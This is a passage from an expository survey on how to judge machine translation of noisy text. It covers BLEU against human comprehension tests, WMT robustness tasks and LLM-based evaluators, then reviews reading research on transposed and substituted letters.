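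Forcada and colleagues also tried gap-filling. A program removes words from the reference, and the reader restores them with the machine translation as a hint. Sixty people filled gaps in one sentence per document, taking about a minute per sentence. They filled 58 percent of the gaps correctly with a translation and 19 percent without one. Counting synonyms as correct raised the figures to about 76 and 31 percent.

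| Translation | BLEU | Comprehension | Gaps filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 30.6 | 0.753 | 0.592 |
| Bing | 28.1 | 0.709 | 0.618 |
| Moses, built by the researchers | 24.1 | 0.594 | 0.550 |
| Systran | 20.3 | 0.680 | 0.569 |
| Professional | – | 0.813 | – |

BLEU ranks Moses above Systran, but readers understood more from Systran on both tests. Across the four systems, BLEU and comprehension correlate at 0.62. The difference between Moses and Systran was not statistically significant on either test, and only one reader answered the questions for each version of a document, so this is only weak evidence that BLEU ranked Systran too low. Readers of the professional translations, which serve as a control, also lost almost a fifth of the marks, so not every wrong answer can be attributed to a system's translation.

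Comprehension tests measure intelligibility and adequacy together, because a reader can answer wrongly after misunderstanding an accurate translation or after understanding an inaccurate one. Readers' confidence can also differ from their scores. In an English-Swedish study that Forcada and colleagues cite, readers of one system's output gave more correct answers than readers of the human translation, but were less sure of their answers.

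### One translation, eight results

The table applies each method to "Take the tablets before eating".

| Method | What the judge sees | What it measures | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALPAC intelligibility | Output | Output intelligibility | 9, the best |
| ALPAC informativeness | Output, then source or reference | Adequacy | 9, the worst |
| Fluency rating | Output | Grammar and naturalness | Top mark |
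| Adequacy rating | Output with source or reference | Adequacy | Low or middling |
| Direct assessment | Usually output with source or reference | Usually adequacy | Depends on the rater |
| MQM | Output and source | Adequacy and fluency, by error | One major error |
| Comprehension questions | Output | Correct information that reaches the reader | Depends on the question |
| Gap-filling | Output and a reference with gaps | Correct information at the gaps | Full marks |

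If a translation drops the "not" from "Do not take the tablets before eating", readers will wrongly answer "Should patients take the tablets before eating?" but correctly answer "What should patients not take before eating?", because the second question reveals the negation. Gap-filling has the same weakness. Forcada and colleagues never removed very common function words, which normally include "not", so the reader would see something like "Do not take the ____ before eating" and correctly fill in "tablets".

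### Ratings of noisy text

WMT ran two competitions on noisy text and collected human ratings in both. *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (Li, Michel and colleagues, 2019) describes the first, which used Reddit comments with misspellings, slang, grammatical errors and mixed languages. Professional translators saw the source, the reference and the output side by side and rated both translations from 1 to 100, without knowing which was the reference.

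BLEU scores correlated closely with the systems' average human ratings, but the systems varied widely in quality. From English to French, the correlation was 0.94 across four systems, one of which scored far below the others on both measures. Without that system, the correlation is 0.51. In three of the four translation directions, one pair of neighbouring systems was ranked in the opposite order by BLEU and by the raters.

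BLEU could be badly wrong on single sentences. For a Japanese comment that called something cute, one system wrote "Cute" with the writer's emoticon and scored 76, while another wrote "It's cute." without the emoticon and scored 0.

*PheMT* (2020) reanalysed the ratings for five systems and found that accuracy on proper nouns and accuracy on abbreviated nouns each had a correlation above 0.9 with the ratings. A measure can easily reach 0.9 over five systems that differ greatly in quality.

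The second competition, described in *Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (Specia, Li and colleagues, 2020), was harder. It used Wikipedia editors' comments chosen to provoke serious errors, more Reddit comments, and transcripts from a speech collection. Three professional translators rated each of 400 outputs per system from 1 to 5. The correlation between these ratings and BLEU ranged from 0.52 to 0.97. In Japanese-to-English translation, one commercial system tied for the best BLEU score but had the lowest human rating.

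The new scale had no obvious place for a fluent but false translation, such as "Take the tablets before eating" when the source says something else. Level 1 was for incomprehensible text, and level 2 was for text with errors that did not mistranslate the overall intent. However, raters who gave a 1 or 2 also had to say whether the translation contained a "catastrophic" error, such as a reversed negation, a wrong name or number, a health risk or an insult absent from the source.

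Raters flagged such errors in 49 to 76 percent of the systems' translations of Wikipedia comments, 36 to 51 percent for Reddit and 6 to 15 percent for the speech transcripts. They also flagged 23 percent of the human reference translations of the Wikipedia comments. Specia and colleagues suspect that raters sometimes flagged an insult that was already in the source. Comparing the systems with the references is therefore more informative than either percentage alone.

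Speech recognition produces another kind of noise. In *Robust Neural Machine Translation for Clean and Noisy Speech Transcripts*, Di Gangi, Enyedi and colleagues (2019) translated automatic transcripts of English TED talks into Italian. About 11 percent of the words in the transcripts were wrong. They compared a system trained on clean transcripts with one trained on both clean and noisy transcripts. Eleven annotators compared the translations of 260 sentences without knowing which system had produced which, giving 780 judgments. The annotators preferred the system trained on both kinds of transcript 21.7 percent of the time and the system trained only on clean transcripts 10.5 percent of the time, and called the remaining 68 percent ties.

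The preference agrees with BLEU, which was 28.2 for the second system and 25.9 for the first. The large share of ties fits the earlier finding that people seldom notice differences of less than about three BLEU points. Agreement between annotators was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Di Gangi and colleagues noticed that the better system mostly repaired punctuation and small words such as articles and prepositions. Errors in words that carried the meaning generally remained, so the gain in BLEU may reflect translations that were smoother but not much more accurate.

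### The best evidence for BLEU

The strongest evidence that BLEU tracks human judgment on noisy text comes from Supryadi, Pan and Xiong (2024), in *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*. They collected 1,001 noisy Indonesian comments from Twitter and translated them into Chinese with four versions of NLLB. They marked the errors in the translations by hand, using MQM categories and giving a critical error ten times the weight of a minor one. The resulting quality scores had a correlation of 0.86 with BLEU and 0.87 with chrF++, a version of chrF that also matches words.

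These results deserve weight because the noise came from real users and the annotators looked specifically for mistranslations and omissions, which a fluent sentence can hide. Together with the 2019 ratings, they suggest that BLEU is usually a good guide for choosing between systems for noisy text, at least when the gap in scores is large.

However, each correlation is calculated from only four data points, the average scores of the four systems, not from the scores of 1,001 sentences. The 95 percent confidence interval around 0.86 therefore runs from −0.59 to almost 1. BLEU also ranked the two weakest systems in the wrong order, giving 11.4 to the one that annotators scored at 2.2 and 11.0 to the one they scored at 5.5. Supryadi and colleagues conclude that chrF++ is the more dependable score, but with only four systems, the difference between 0.86 and 0.87 is too small to establish that.

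The other studies have similarly few data points:

| Text and translation direction | Systems | Lowest and highest BLEU | Correlation of BLEU with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit 2019, English to French | 4 | 24.2 and 41.4 | 0.94 |
| Reddit 2019, French to English | 6 | 29.9 and 47.9 | about 0.97 or higher |
| Reddit 2019, English to Japanese | 4 | 11.1 and 17.7 | about 0.97 or higher |
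| Reddit 2019, Japanese to English | 5 | 6.4 and 16.4 | about 0.97 or higher |
| Wikipedia 2020, English to German | 7 | 30.2 and 48.0 | 0.97 |
| Wikipedia 2020, English to Japanese | 5 | 18.2 and 25.4 | 0.78 |
| Reddit 2020, Japanese to English | 5 | 13.3 and 15.3 | 0.65 |
| Reddit 2020, English to Japanese | 4 | 16.2 and 18.8 | 0.52 |
| Speech 2020, German to English | 7 | 30.8 and 45.4 | 0.79 |
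| Twitter 2024, Indonesian to Chinese | 4 | 11.0 and 14.0 | 0.86 |

The two lowest correlations come from the comparisons in which all the systems were within three BLEU points of each other. This would be expected if BLEU separates good systems from bad ones but not systems of similar quality from each other.

All these studies compare different systems on the same noisy text. None had people rate translations of a clean version, so they do not test whether typos that lower a system's BLEU score by ten points also make its translations harder to understand, or how much harder. They also do not isolate misspellings, which were only one of ten kinds of noise in the Indonesian comments.

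### Why averages agree when sentences do not

A score can rank systems perfectly and still be useless for judging single sentences. In this invented example, three systems translate the same four sentences. Each cell gives the human rating followed by the BLEU score. For simplicity, a system's BLEU score is the average over its sentences.

| Sentence | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
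| 1 | 70, 35 | 80, 10 | 90, 15 |
| 2 | 70, 5 | 40, 40 | 90, 45 |
| 3 | 30, 35 | 40, 10 | 50, 15 |
| 4 | 30, 5 | 80, 40 | 50, 45 |
| Average | 50, 20 | 60, 25 | 70, 30 |

Average BLEU and average human understanding rise together across systems, with a correlation of 1. Across the 12 individual translations, the correlation is 0.10. Choosing the better of two translations of the same sentence by BLEU gives the right answer in 6 of 12 cases, no better than chance.

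BLEU scores some sentences too low and others too high, but these errors cancel in the average. If single-sentence scores vary randomly by 15 points, the average over 1,001 sentences varies by only about half a point (15 ÷ √1001). Real data show a similar contrast between single sentences and averages. In Michel and colleagues' study, BLEU's correlation with human ratings of 1,200 individual translations was only 0.357.

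BLEU's errors average out over a large test set only if they are random. If a certain typo regularly makes a system drop "not", BLEU will consistently underestimate the harm to understanding, and if another typo mainly makes the system choose synonyms, BLEU will consistently exaggerate the harm. This can distort a comparison of letter changes, because each kind of change may cause its own kind of translation error.

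### Disagreement, cost and the visible reference

Human judgments also vary between annotators. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) measured how well professional annotators agreed. Their agreement on MQM scores for two language pairs was well below 0.667, the usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. The overlap between the stretches of text that annotators marked as errors, measured by F1 (where 1 means full agreement), was 0.51 for errors of any kind and only 0.14 for spelling errors.

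When raters disagreed in 2020, the WMT organisers added more raters until the scores for a translation were no more than one level apart. This removes careless ratings, but it also hides real differences in how readers understand a sentence. ALPAC found little variation between its trained raters but still recommended at least three or four per sentence.

Measuring human understanding takes time. ALPAC's 36 raters each spent an hour in training and four and a half hours rating, 198 hours in total. Comprehension tests also need people to write the questions, produce control translations and mark the answers. Gap-filling avoids most of this work because a program can make the gaps and check the words. Almaghout and colleagues cite studies in which AI assistance reduced the budget for ESA by 24 percent and the time for MQM by up to 12 percent.

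Showing raters the reference translation is convenient but can distort the result. Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, lists it among three flaws in WMT's 2019 news evaluation, along with too little context and raters with limited translation skills. An evaluation that addressed all three supported only one of the claims that machines had matched or surpassed human translators.

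Showing raters the reference translation causes two problems in a noise test. Someone who has just read "Do not take the tablets before eating" knows what a garbled translation is supposed to mean and may find it clearer than a real user would. Raters may also mark down correct translations that are worded differently from the reference, which would bring their ratings closer to BLEU scores and make BLEU look like a better measure than it is. Specia and colleagues included the reference to give raters an example of a good translation. That is reasonable for rating adequacy, but it means that neither WMT competition measured intelligibility on its own.

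### Can a machine do the reading?

Language models can write comprehension questions and answer them, which would remove most of the cost. *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called TREQA that does this for translated paragraphs. One model writes questions about the source or the reference. A model then answers them twice, once from the source or reference and once from the translation. A trained scorer rates how similar each pair of answers is, and TREQA's score is the average.

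One test counted a metric as right when it preferred the same translation of a literary paragraph as an expert did. On 180 comparisons, the best version of TREQA was right 65 percent of the time, against 62 percent for COMET and 52 percent for chrF. Its lead over COMET could be due to chance. On a second dataset, TREQA was right in 40 to 59 percent of cases, depending on the language and the model.

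The order of the translations also affected the results. When the question-writing model was given the competing translations, it often copied its answer key from the first one, and accuracy fell below chance if that was the worse translation. Having a model answer the questions again from the reference reduced the problem. The questions could also change between runs, even with randomness switched off.

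Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) designed a similar method, *AskQE*, for an English speaker who must decide whether to use a translation into a language they can't read. A model writes questions about the English source and answers them from the source, then from a machine translation of the output back into English. For the tablets example in reverse, the question "Should patients take the tablets before eating?" would get "no" from the source and "yes" from the back-translation, and the user would be warned.

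The AskQE paper planted errors in translations of texts about COVID-19. Answers overlapped most, at 0.815 on a scale up to 1, when the error was a misspelling, and least, at 0.496, when it changed the meaning. The difference was much smaller for real errors in medical translations, where translations without errors scored 0.736 and those with critical errors scored 0.688. AskQE's best correlation with human error annotations was only 0.265, but this was higher than for the three other methods compared. When the task was to accept or reject each translation in a simulation, AskQE matched the professionals' verdict 75.75 percent of the time, compared with 68.85 percent for the best competing method.

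Neither team compared the model's answers with those of human readers. A model may read garbled text better than people do (GPT-4, for example, can restore scrambled sentences), so it could answer correctly from a translation that most people would give up on. In AskQE, the system that translates the output back into English may also repair misspellings and bad grammar before the model reads it. Both methods estimate adequacy, but they cannot replace human readers for judging whether a translation is intelligible.

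Language models that rate translations directly have a stronger record. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash's ratings correlated with native speakers' ratings at 0.73 or more in all five languages tested, compared with 0.27 to 0.62 for COMET and chrF++. Ratings from two human ESA raters typically correlate at about 0.48, though that figure comes from other data. Giving Gemini a reference translation made little difference. Almaghout and colleagues are more cautious. The models they tested, including the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched human agreement on some tasks but did worse at finding minor errors. On spelling errors, the models' F1 with human annotators was 0.06 or less.

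### A test with readers

Researchers still run reading studies when the reader's experience matters. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), 15 keen readers compared human and AI translations of 15 long book excerpts. Each read both versions of a text, which suits a study of preferences. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) likewise has raters judge several translations at once. In a test of intelligibility, each reader must see only one version of a text, because reading the clean version would help them understand the noisy one.

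A workable test of intelligibility under noise could use 48 German texts of about 100 words, translated into English by one system, with six conditions:

| Condition | What readers receive |
|---|---|
| No text | Only the questions |
| Human translation | A professional translation of the clean text |
| Clean baseline | The system's translation of the clean text |
| Transposition | Its translation after two inner letters change places in one word in ten |
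| Substitution | Its translation after one inner letter is replaced in the same words |
| Deletion | Its translation after one inner letter is removed from the same words |

The no-text condition shows how many answers people can guess, and the human translation shows how many they miss even with a good text. Comparing the three noisy conditions with the clean baseline isolates the effect of the typos. Putting typos in the same words in all three noisy conditions ensures that an important word isn't misspelled in one and correct in another.

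The readers would be 120 English speakers who know no German, in six groups of 20. Each would read all 48 texts once, eight in each condition, and the conditions would rotate across the groups so that every text appears in every condition. At two minutes per text, this would take about 190 hours in total, roughly as much as ALPAC's experiment.

For each text, a writer who has seen only the clean German would prepare four questions. At least one should depend on a negation, a number or a name, and none should reveal the answer to another. Readers would first rate the text on ALPAC's intelligibility scale. They would then answer each question in their own words, or write "the text does not say", and state how confident they are.

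To separate intelligibility from adequacy, markers would check each answer twice, once against the German text and once against a key to the translation's meaning, which two editors prepare from the English alone. If the editors cannot agree on what a passage means, it counts as unintelligible. A reader who answers "yes, before eating" has understood the tablets translation but received false information, so the answer would be marked wrong against the German text and right against the key.

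Each condition would produce 3,840 answers. If about 70 percent are correct and the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is about one percentage point. Answers from the same reader or about the same text are not independent, so it is safer to double the standard error to two points, which gives a 95 percent margin of error of about four points. In Forcada and colleagues' test, the best system differed from the worst by 16 points and from the professional translations by 6.

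Researchers could then compare the change in BLEU with the change in correct answers for each kind of typo. To test whether the source is still readable, a separate group of German speakers would answer the same questions from the clean or misspelled German. If the typos don't lower the German speakers' scores but do lower the scores of English readers using the translations, the system has failed to cope with misspellings that people can understand.

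## What rearranged letters cost a reader

In September 2003, a message spread across the internet that began "Aoccdrnig to a rscheearch at Cmabrigde Uinervtisy" and claimed that the order of the letters in a word does not matter as long as the first and last are in place. The scrambled German sentence that Belinkov and Bisk gave to a native speaker was a version of it. The message is easy to read, but its main claims are wrong, and psychologists have since measured how much rearranged letters slow readers down.

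### The "Cmabrigde" message

Matt Davis, a language researcher at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, knew of nobody in the city doing such research. He tested the message's rule on three BBC headlines. The first and last letters of every word stay in place, but most readers will find each headline harder to read than the one before. The table shows the second headline in full and the beginnings of the other two.

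| Scrambled by the rule | Original |
|---|---|
| A vheclie epxledod at a plocie cehckipont near the UN haduqertares | A vehicle exploded at a police checkpoint near the UN headquarters |
| Big ccunoil tax ineesacrs tihs yaer hvae seezueqd the inmcoes of mnay pneosenirs | Big council tax increases this year have squeezed the incomes of many pensioners |
| A dootcr has aimttded the magltheuansr of a tageene ceacnr pintaet | A doctor has admitted the manslaughter of a teenage cancer patient |

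In the first headline, letters stay roughly in their own half of the word, so "exploded" becomes "epxledod". In the other two, letters can move anywhere between the first and last letters, and the *n* and *s* of "manslaughter" each move seven places.

Matt Davis gives several reasons why the original message is so easy to read. Words of two or three letters can't change under the rule, and they include most of the small grammatical words. In the sentence that ends "you can sitll raed it wouthit porbelm", 8 of the 15 words are intact, although readers may not notice. In many of the others, only neighbouring letters are swapped. The changes also tend to preserve the sound of a word, as in "toatl" rather than "ttaol", and none produces another English word, as "slat" would for "salt". Finally, the text is predictable, so readers can often guess what comes next.

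The message also claims that people read each word as a whole and not letter by letter, which is only partly right. Davis cites a 2003 experiment by Pelli, Farell and Moore in which people read words through visual noise, similar to television static. They did only as well as they could have by identifying letters one at a time, and worse than an ideal observer who could recognise a word from its overall shape.

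The idea behind the message appeared earlier in Rawlinson (1976), *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition*, a PhD thesis at the University of Nottingham that reported about 36 small experiments. Some shuffled all but the first two and last two letters of each word. Others replaced those middle letters with x's, to test whether a misplaced letter helps more than no letter. Rawlinson concluded that people identify the middle letters of a word largely regardless of their position. In a 1999 letter to *New Scientist*, Rawlinson recalled that shuffling the middle letters had little or no effect on skilled readers' understanding, and that one fast reader noticed only four or five errors on a page of muddled text. The main findings never appeared as journal papers because reviewers rejected them.

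### Slower reading and lost words

Even unnoticed misspellings can slow readers down. In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) recorded the eye movements of 30 students at the University of Durham as they read 80 sentences. The altered sentences had two neighbouring letters swapped in every content word of five or more letters, about 40 percent of all words. A fixation is a pause of the eye on one spot, and a regression is a move back to earlier text.

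| Letters exchanged | Example | Words per minute | Loss of speed | Fixations per sentence | Share that were regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | – | 10.4 | 15.0% |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% | 11.4 | 17.6% |
| At the end | problme | 189 | 26% | 12.6 | 17.5% |
| At the beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 36% | 13.0 | 21.5% |

One of the sentences was "The boy cuold not slove the probelm so he aksed for help", which scored 0 in the earlier BLEU example. Sentences with this kind of error slowed the students by about a ninth.

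The delay per word is also small. At 255 words a minute, the average word takes 235 milliseconds, and at 227 it takes 264. If the altered 40 percent of words caused the whole delay, each exchange of letters inside a word added about 73 milliseconds, less than a third of the usual time for a word. Exchanges at the beginning of a word slowed readers several times as much.

The students answered questions about the sentences accurately, but half of them said they had not understood a few words. Slower reading and lost meaning are therefore separate effects, since a reader may recover every word but take longer, or miss a word and still understand the sentence well enough to answer a question about it.

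Warrington, McGowan and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, checked more directly whether readers understood individual words. Twenty adults aged 18 to 27 and 20 aged 65 to 76 read sentences in which every altered word had two neighbouring letters exchanged. They answered 94 percent of the yes-or-no questions correctly, and the exchanges made no significant difference to accuracy, wherever in the word they were. The readers then reread the same sentences and circled any words they did not understand. Thirty-one of the 40 circled no word with exchanged letters, and nobody circled more than two. They circled nine out of ten random strings, such as "eoynam", so they were taking the task seriously.

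These readers reported fewer problems than the Durham students, perhaps because they were seeing the sentences for the second time when they circled words. Warrington and colleagues had also avoided names and letter swaps that produced another word.

Both studies are good evidence that people can follow the general meaning of a text when about two words in five contain one letter exchange, but weaker evidence that they recover every important detail. The questions covered only 30 to 40 percent of the sentences, and a reader who guessed would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right. Short words such as "not" stayed intact. Warrington and colleagues also told their readers in advance that some letters might be mixed up and asked them to concentrate on understanding. Someone skimming an email might not take the extra time to work out an unfamiliar string.

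### Why some exchanges are harder to read than others

The position of the exchange mattered in later experiments too. In *Eye movements when reading transposed text*, Sarah White and three colleagues (2008) found that exchanges at the beginning of a word disrupted reading most, and that rare words with exchanges took longer to read than common ones. In Warrington and colleagues' first experiment, sentences with exchanges at the ends of words took about 425 milliseconds longer to read than those with internal exchanges, and sentences with exchanges at the beginnings took about 457 milliseconds longer still.

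*Reading transposed text* (Blythe, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) found that reading times also rose with the distance between the two swapped letters. The study changed "ligament" to "liagment", "limagent" or "lieamgnt", where the swapped letters have zero, one or two letters between them. This helps explain why Davis's third headline is so much harder to read than the original message, and why the 11 percent figure can't be applied to a middle scramble, which can move letters much further than one place.

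In a second experiment, Blythe and colleagues found that swapping a consonant and a vowel, as in "fromat", was more disruptive than swapping two consonants, as in "ssytem", or two vowels, as in "faeture". When people saw the altered words on their own and had to distinguish them from nonwords, they were particularly inaccurate if one letter stood between the two swapped letters. Misspelled search terms and labels also appear without a surrounding sentence, so they may be harder to understand than the same errors in running text.

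Pagán, Blythe and Liversedge (2021), in *The influence of children's reading ability on initial letter position encoding*, varied both the distance between exchanged letters and their position in the word. They exchanged the first and second, first and third, or second and third letters, which would turn "problem" into "rpoblem", "orpblem" or "porblem". Exchanging the first and third letters disrupted reading the most for both children and adults, and exchanging the second and third disrupted it the least.

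Word structure may also matter. Rayner and colleagues, citing their earlier work, report that "susnhine" is harder to read than "sunhsine". The first swaps letters across the boundary between "sun" and "shine", while the second swaps letters within "shine". However, *Flexible letter-position coding in Chinese-English L2 bilinguals* (Man, Parker and Taylor, 2024) reports that experiments on such boundaries have given mixed results.

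### Age, skill and second languages

Most of these experiments used university students, who read a great deal. In Warrington and colleagues' study, older adults read more slowly than younger adults, and letter exchanges at the beginnings of words delayed them more. The extra delay came from rereading. In a second experiment, the computer corrected each word as soon as the reader's eyes had moved past it, and both age groups lost about the same amount of time. Older readers seem to recognise a misspelled word about as well as younger ones but check it more thoroughly when they return to it.

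Pagán and colleagues found that rearranged letters disrupted reading for longer in children than in adults, and for longest in the children who read less well. Reading skill seems to make less difference among adults who read well. Lee, Pagán and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading*, tested 100 students and staff at the University of Southampton. A word such as "monkey" appeared as "mnokey" or "mrekey" in the corner of the reader's eye, then changed to "monkey" when the reader looked at it. Both versions keep four of the six letters in place, but "mnokey" disrupted reading less because it contains all the letters of "monkey". This advantage hardly varied with the readers' scores on tests of spelling, vocabulary and comprehension.

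The volunteers had no reading difficulties and always saw the correct spelling when they looked directly at the word, so the result does not show that typos affect all adults equally. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which dyslexic adults benefited less than other adults from seeing the right letters in the wrong order.

Second-language readers matter for translation because many of them use it to check a text they half understand. Man and colleagues had 54 native Chinese speakers read English sentences containing a word such as "cheaply", either spelled correctly or changed to "chepaly" or "chegely". The readers took longer over "chepaly" than over the correct word, and longest over "chegely", which has two wrong letters. Native speakers show the same order. The differences did not detectably depend on how well the Chinese speakers knew English, but the study had too few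 participants to test this reliably, and most were highly proficient. Beginners might have much more trouble, because they cannot recover words they do not know.

### Why readers tolerate misplaced letters

Davis and Lupker (2017), in *A backwards glance at words*, compare three of psychologists' accounts of how the mind registers the order of letters. The oldest gives every letter a numbered slot, so a *d* in third place has nothing in common with a *d* in fourth place. The second uses ordered pairs of letters, which need not be adjacent. In a common version, the paired letters can have at most two others between them, so "judge" is *ju*, *jd*, *jg*, *ud*, *ug*, *ue*, *dg*, *de* and *ge*. The third keeps single letters but treats their positions as uncertain, so a letter close to its proper place still partly counts.

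The accounts make different predictions about "jugde", which has two exchanged letters, and "jupte", which has two wrong ones:

| Account | What "jugde" shares with "judge" | What "jupte" shares with "judge" |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered slots | 3 of 5 letters | 3 of 5 letters |
| Ordered pairs | 8 of 9 pairs | 2 of 9 pairs |
| Uncertain positions | 3 letters fully and 2 in part | 3 letters |

The usual test is to flash a string of letters for about 50 milliseconds, too briefly for people to notice, then show "JUDGE" and ask whether it is a real word. People answer faster after "jugde" than after "jupte", although both strings have the same three letters in the right places. This rules out the simple slot account, in which readers match each letter only by its position. Both of the other accounts can explain why readers cope with "probelm".

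They disagree about words with the inner letters reversed. Davis and Lupker show how hard such words are to read with a question that begins "Is the cgdirbmae eiaml a ccerrot doitpircsen of the pnemacidert fecad by rredaes". The question follows the same rule as the 2003 message but is harder to read. Some scrambled words may be hard partly because they resemble the wrong word, as "cartnel" resembles "cartel" when the writer meant "central".

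Reversing the inner letters of "computer" gives "cetupmor", which keeps none of the original's ordered pairs. Under the pair account, it is therefore no more similar to "computer" than a string with six wrong inner letters. Under the uncertain-position account, it is somewhat similar, because the *p* and the *u* are each only one place from their original positions. Davis and Lupker found that "cetupmor" did not help people recognise "COMPUTER" in the standard test, but did help in two other versions of it. The spatial-coding model, which is an uncertain-position model, predicted all three results best.

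Both accounts need an extra assumption that gives the outer letters more weight to explain why first letters matter so much. "Problem" has 15 ordered pairs by the rule above, and "rpoblem", "porblem" and "problme" each keep 13 of them. A simple count of pairs therefore predicts that all three will be equally easy to read, but "porblem" is clearly the easiest.

One reason for the extra weight is crowding, which makes a letter harder to identify when other letters are close to it. An inner letter has neighbours on both sides, but the first and last letters have a space on one side. Warrington and colleagues describe an experiment by Johnson and Eisler that filled the spaces between words with # signs. The first letter kept its advantage over the inner letters, but the last letter lost it. So crowding can explain why last letters matter, but first letters must be important for another reason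 as well. People may process letters from left to right, or use the first letter to narrow down the possible words.

Agrawal, Hari and Arun (2020), in *A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex*, offer an explanation based on vision alone. In a display full of copies of "FORGET", people find "OFRGET" easily but struggle to find "FOGRET". "FOGRET" looks more like the original, which would also make it easier to read as "FORGET". Their model adds up the responses of artificial neurons to single letters, weighted by position. It contains no information about words or common letter pairs, but it predicted how quickly people found strings in such displays and how they responded to jumbled words. Knowledge of words could still matter for "rpoblem", since the model explains how similar two strings look, not how a reader works out the meaning of a sentence.

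### How translation researchers used these findings

Belinkov and Bisk cite Rayner and colleagues for the 11 percent loss of speed, but later in the paper they write that they are "unaware of any strong results" on the importance of first and last letters. The study they cite contains such results. It found losses of 26 percent for exchanges at word endings and 36 percent at word beginnings. Belinkov and Bisk also write that there appears to be no evidence that these letters must stay in place for comprehension. That claim is easier to defend, since the Durham students answered the questions accurately even when these letters had moved. But those students saw only two neighbouring letters change places, so their answers are not evidence about the full scramble.

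The 11 percent figure is the closest match for Belinkov and Bisk's swap noise, but it comes from text with exchanges in about 40 percent of all words, while their noise affected every word of four or more letters. If each exchange adds 73 milliseconds, an exchange in every word would reduce reading speed to about 195 words a minute, 24 percent below normal. This calculation overstates how many words swap noise changes, because the shortest words stay the same. But each exchange may slow readers more when the neighbouring words are also misspelled and offer less help.

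In *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2020) used the same kind of swap in AdvRACE, a collection of reading tests they built from passages with multiple-choice questions. When they swapped letters in all words, the text was sometimes hard even for people to understand, so they changed only words of four or more letters that appeared in the question, or in both the passage and the question or its answer options. These made up 7.1 percent of all words.

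Si and colleagues do not report how many people had trouble with the heavier version, or how much, so the claim that people have no trouble with it is an observation, not a measurement. They did test the lighter version. Professional annotators considered all 50 sampled questions answerable and got 94 percent of them right, compared with 100 percent for 50 questions with the original spelling. Si and colleagues attribute the three mistakes to ordinary misreading, not to the swaps. The result is reassuring for light noise, particularly because the altered words were often the ones needed to find the answer, but it does not support the same claim for text in which nearly every longer word has a swap.

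### Beyond English

Belinkov and Bisk translated from French, German and Czech, so it matters whether the English results hold in other languages. Mirault, Snell and Grainger (2019) tested French directly in *Reading without spaces*. Students in Marseille read seven-word sentences in which three words had two neighbouring consonants swapped, always well inside the word. Each swap added 67 milliseconds to the time readers spent looking at the word, close to the 73 milliseconds estimated above for English. The two figures were calculated differently, so the close match may be partly luck, but French readers clearly do not find such errors much harder than English readers do.

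The delay rose to 83 milliseconds when Mirault and colleagues removed the spaces between words. Without spaces, readers have to recognise a word to know where it ends, so a misspelling disrupts both tasks. Thai normally has no spaces between words, and swapped letters also slow Thai readers. But adding spaces did not change that delay in an earlier study that Mirault and colleagues cite, perhaps because Thai readers are used to finding word boundaries without them.

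The evidence for German is less direct. Pagán and colleagues cite an experiment in which German children also tolerated misplaced letters, but the children saw the exchanged letters only before their eyes reached the word. The experiment shows that German readers do not rely on fixed letter positions either, but it does not measure how quickly they would read a page of misspelled German. If exchanges across the parts of a word really are harder to read, long German compounds could cause more trouble than typical English words.

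Rearranged letters are much more likely to mislead readers of Hebrew. Written Hebrew omits most vowels, so many words differ only in the order of a few consonants. *Letter Position Dyslexia in Fingerspelling* gives the example of כבלים ("cables"), which becomes כלבים ("dogs") when its second and third letters change places. Swapping neighbouring consonants inside a word is the kind of change that hinders English and French readers least, but here a Hebrew reader without helpful context would read a different word.

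Chinese readers also tolerate some disorder, but in whole characters. According to *The Character Position Encoding of Parafoveal Semantic Previews Is Flexible*, many experiments have found that people process a word such as 西装 ("suit") faster after glimpsing its characters reversed (装西) than after glimpsing unrelated characters. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Coding of Morpheme Position Information in Tibetan Reading*, tested two-character Tibetan words and found that reading times were shortest when the characters were in the correct order. Each character in these words carries meaning, so swapping two of them is more like turning "sunshine" into "shinesun" than into "sunhsine". Reading speeds measured with English letter swaps therefore can't be used to predict how much a typing error would slow a reader of Chinese or Tibetan.

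## What replaced, missing and added letters cost a reader

Fewer reading experiments have tested replaced, missing and added letters than exchanged ones, but one from 1975 suggests that wrong letters harm reading far more than misplaced ones do.

### Replaced letters

In *Reading mutilated text* (1975), Rayner and Kaiser replaced letters at the beginning, inside or at the end of words, some with letters that looked like the originals and others with letters that did not. Rayner and colleagues summarise the results in their 2006 paper on jumbled letters. The table shows them beside the 2006 results for exchanged letters, converted from words per minute. A value of 2 means reading took twice as long as with normal text.

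| Position in the word | Two letters exchanged | Similar-looking letters substituted | Dissimilar letters substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | 1.12 (probelm) | 2 (pncblem) | 3 (prkylem) |
| End | 1.35 (problme) | 2 (problnc) | 3 (problky) |
| Beginning | 1.56 (rpoblem) | 2.5 (qroblem) | 4 (fyoblem) |

Substitution also reduced comprehension in every case except similar-looking letters inside the word. Rayner and colleagues do not say by how much.

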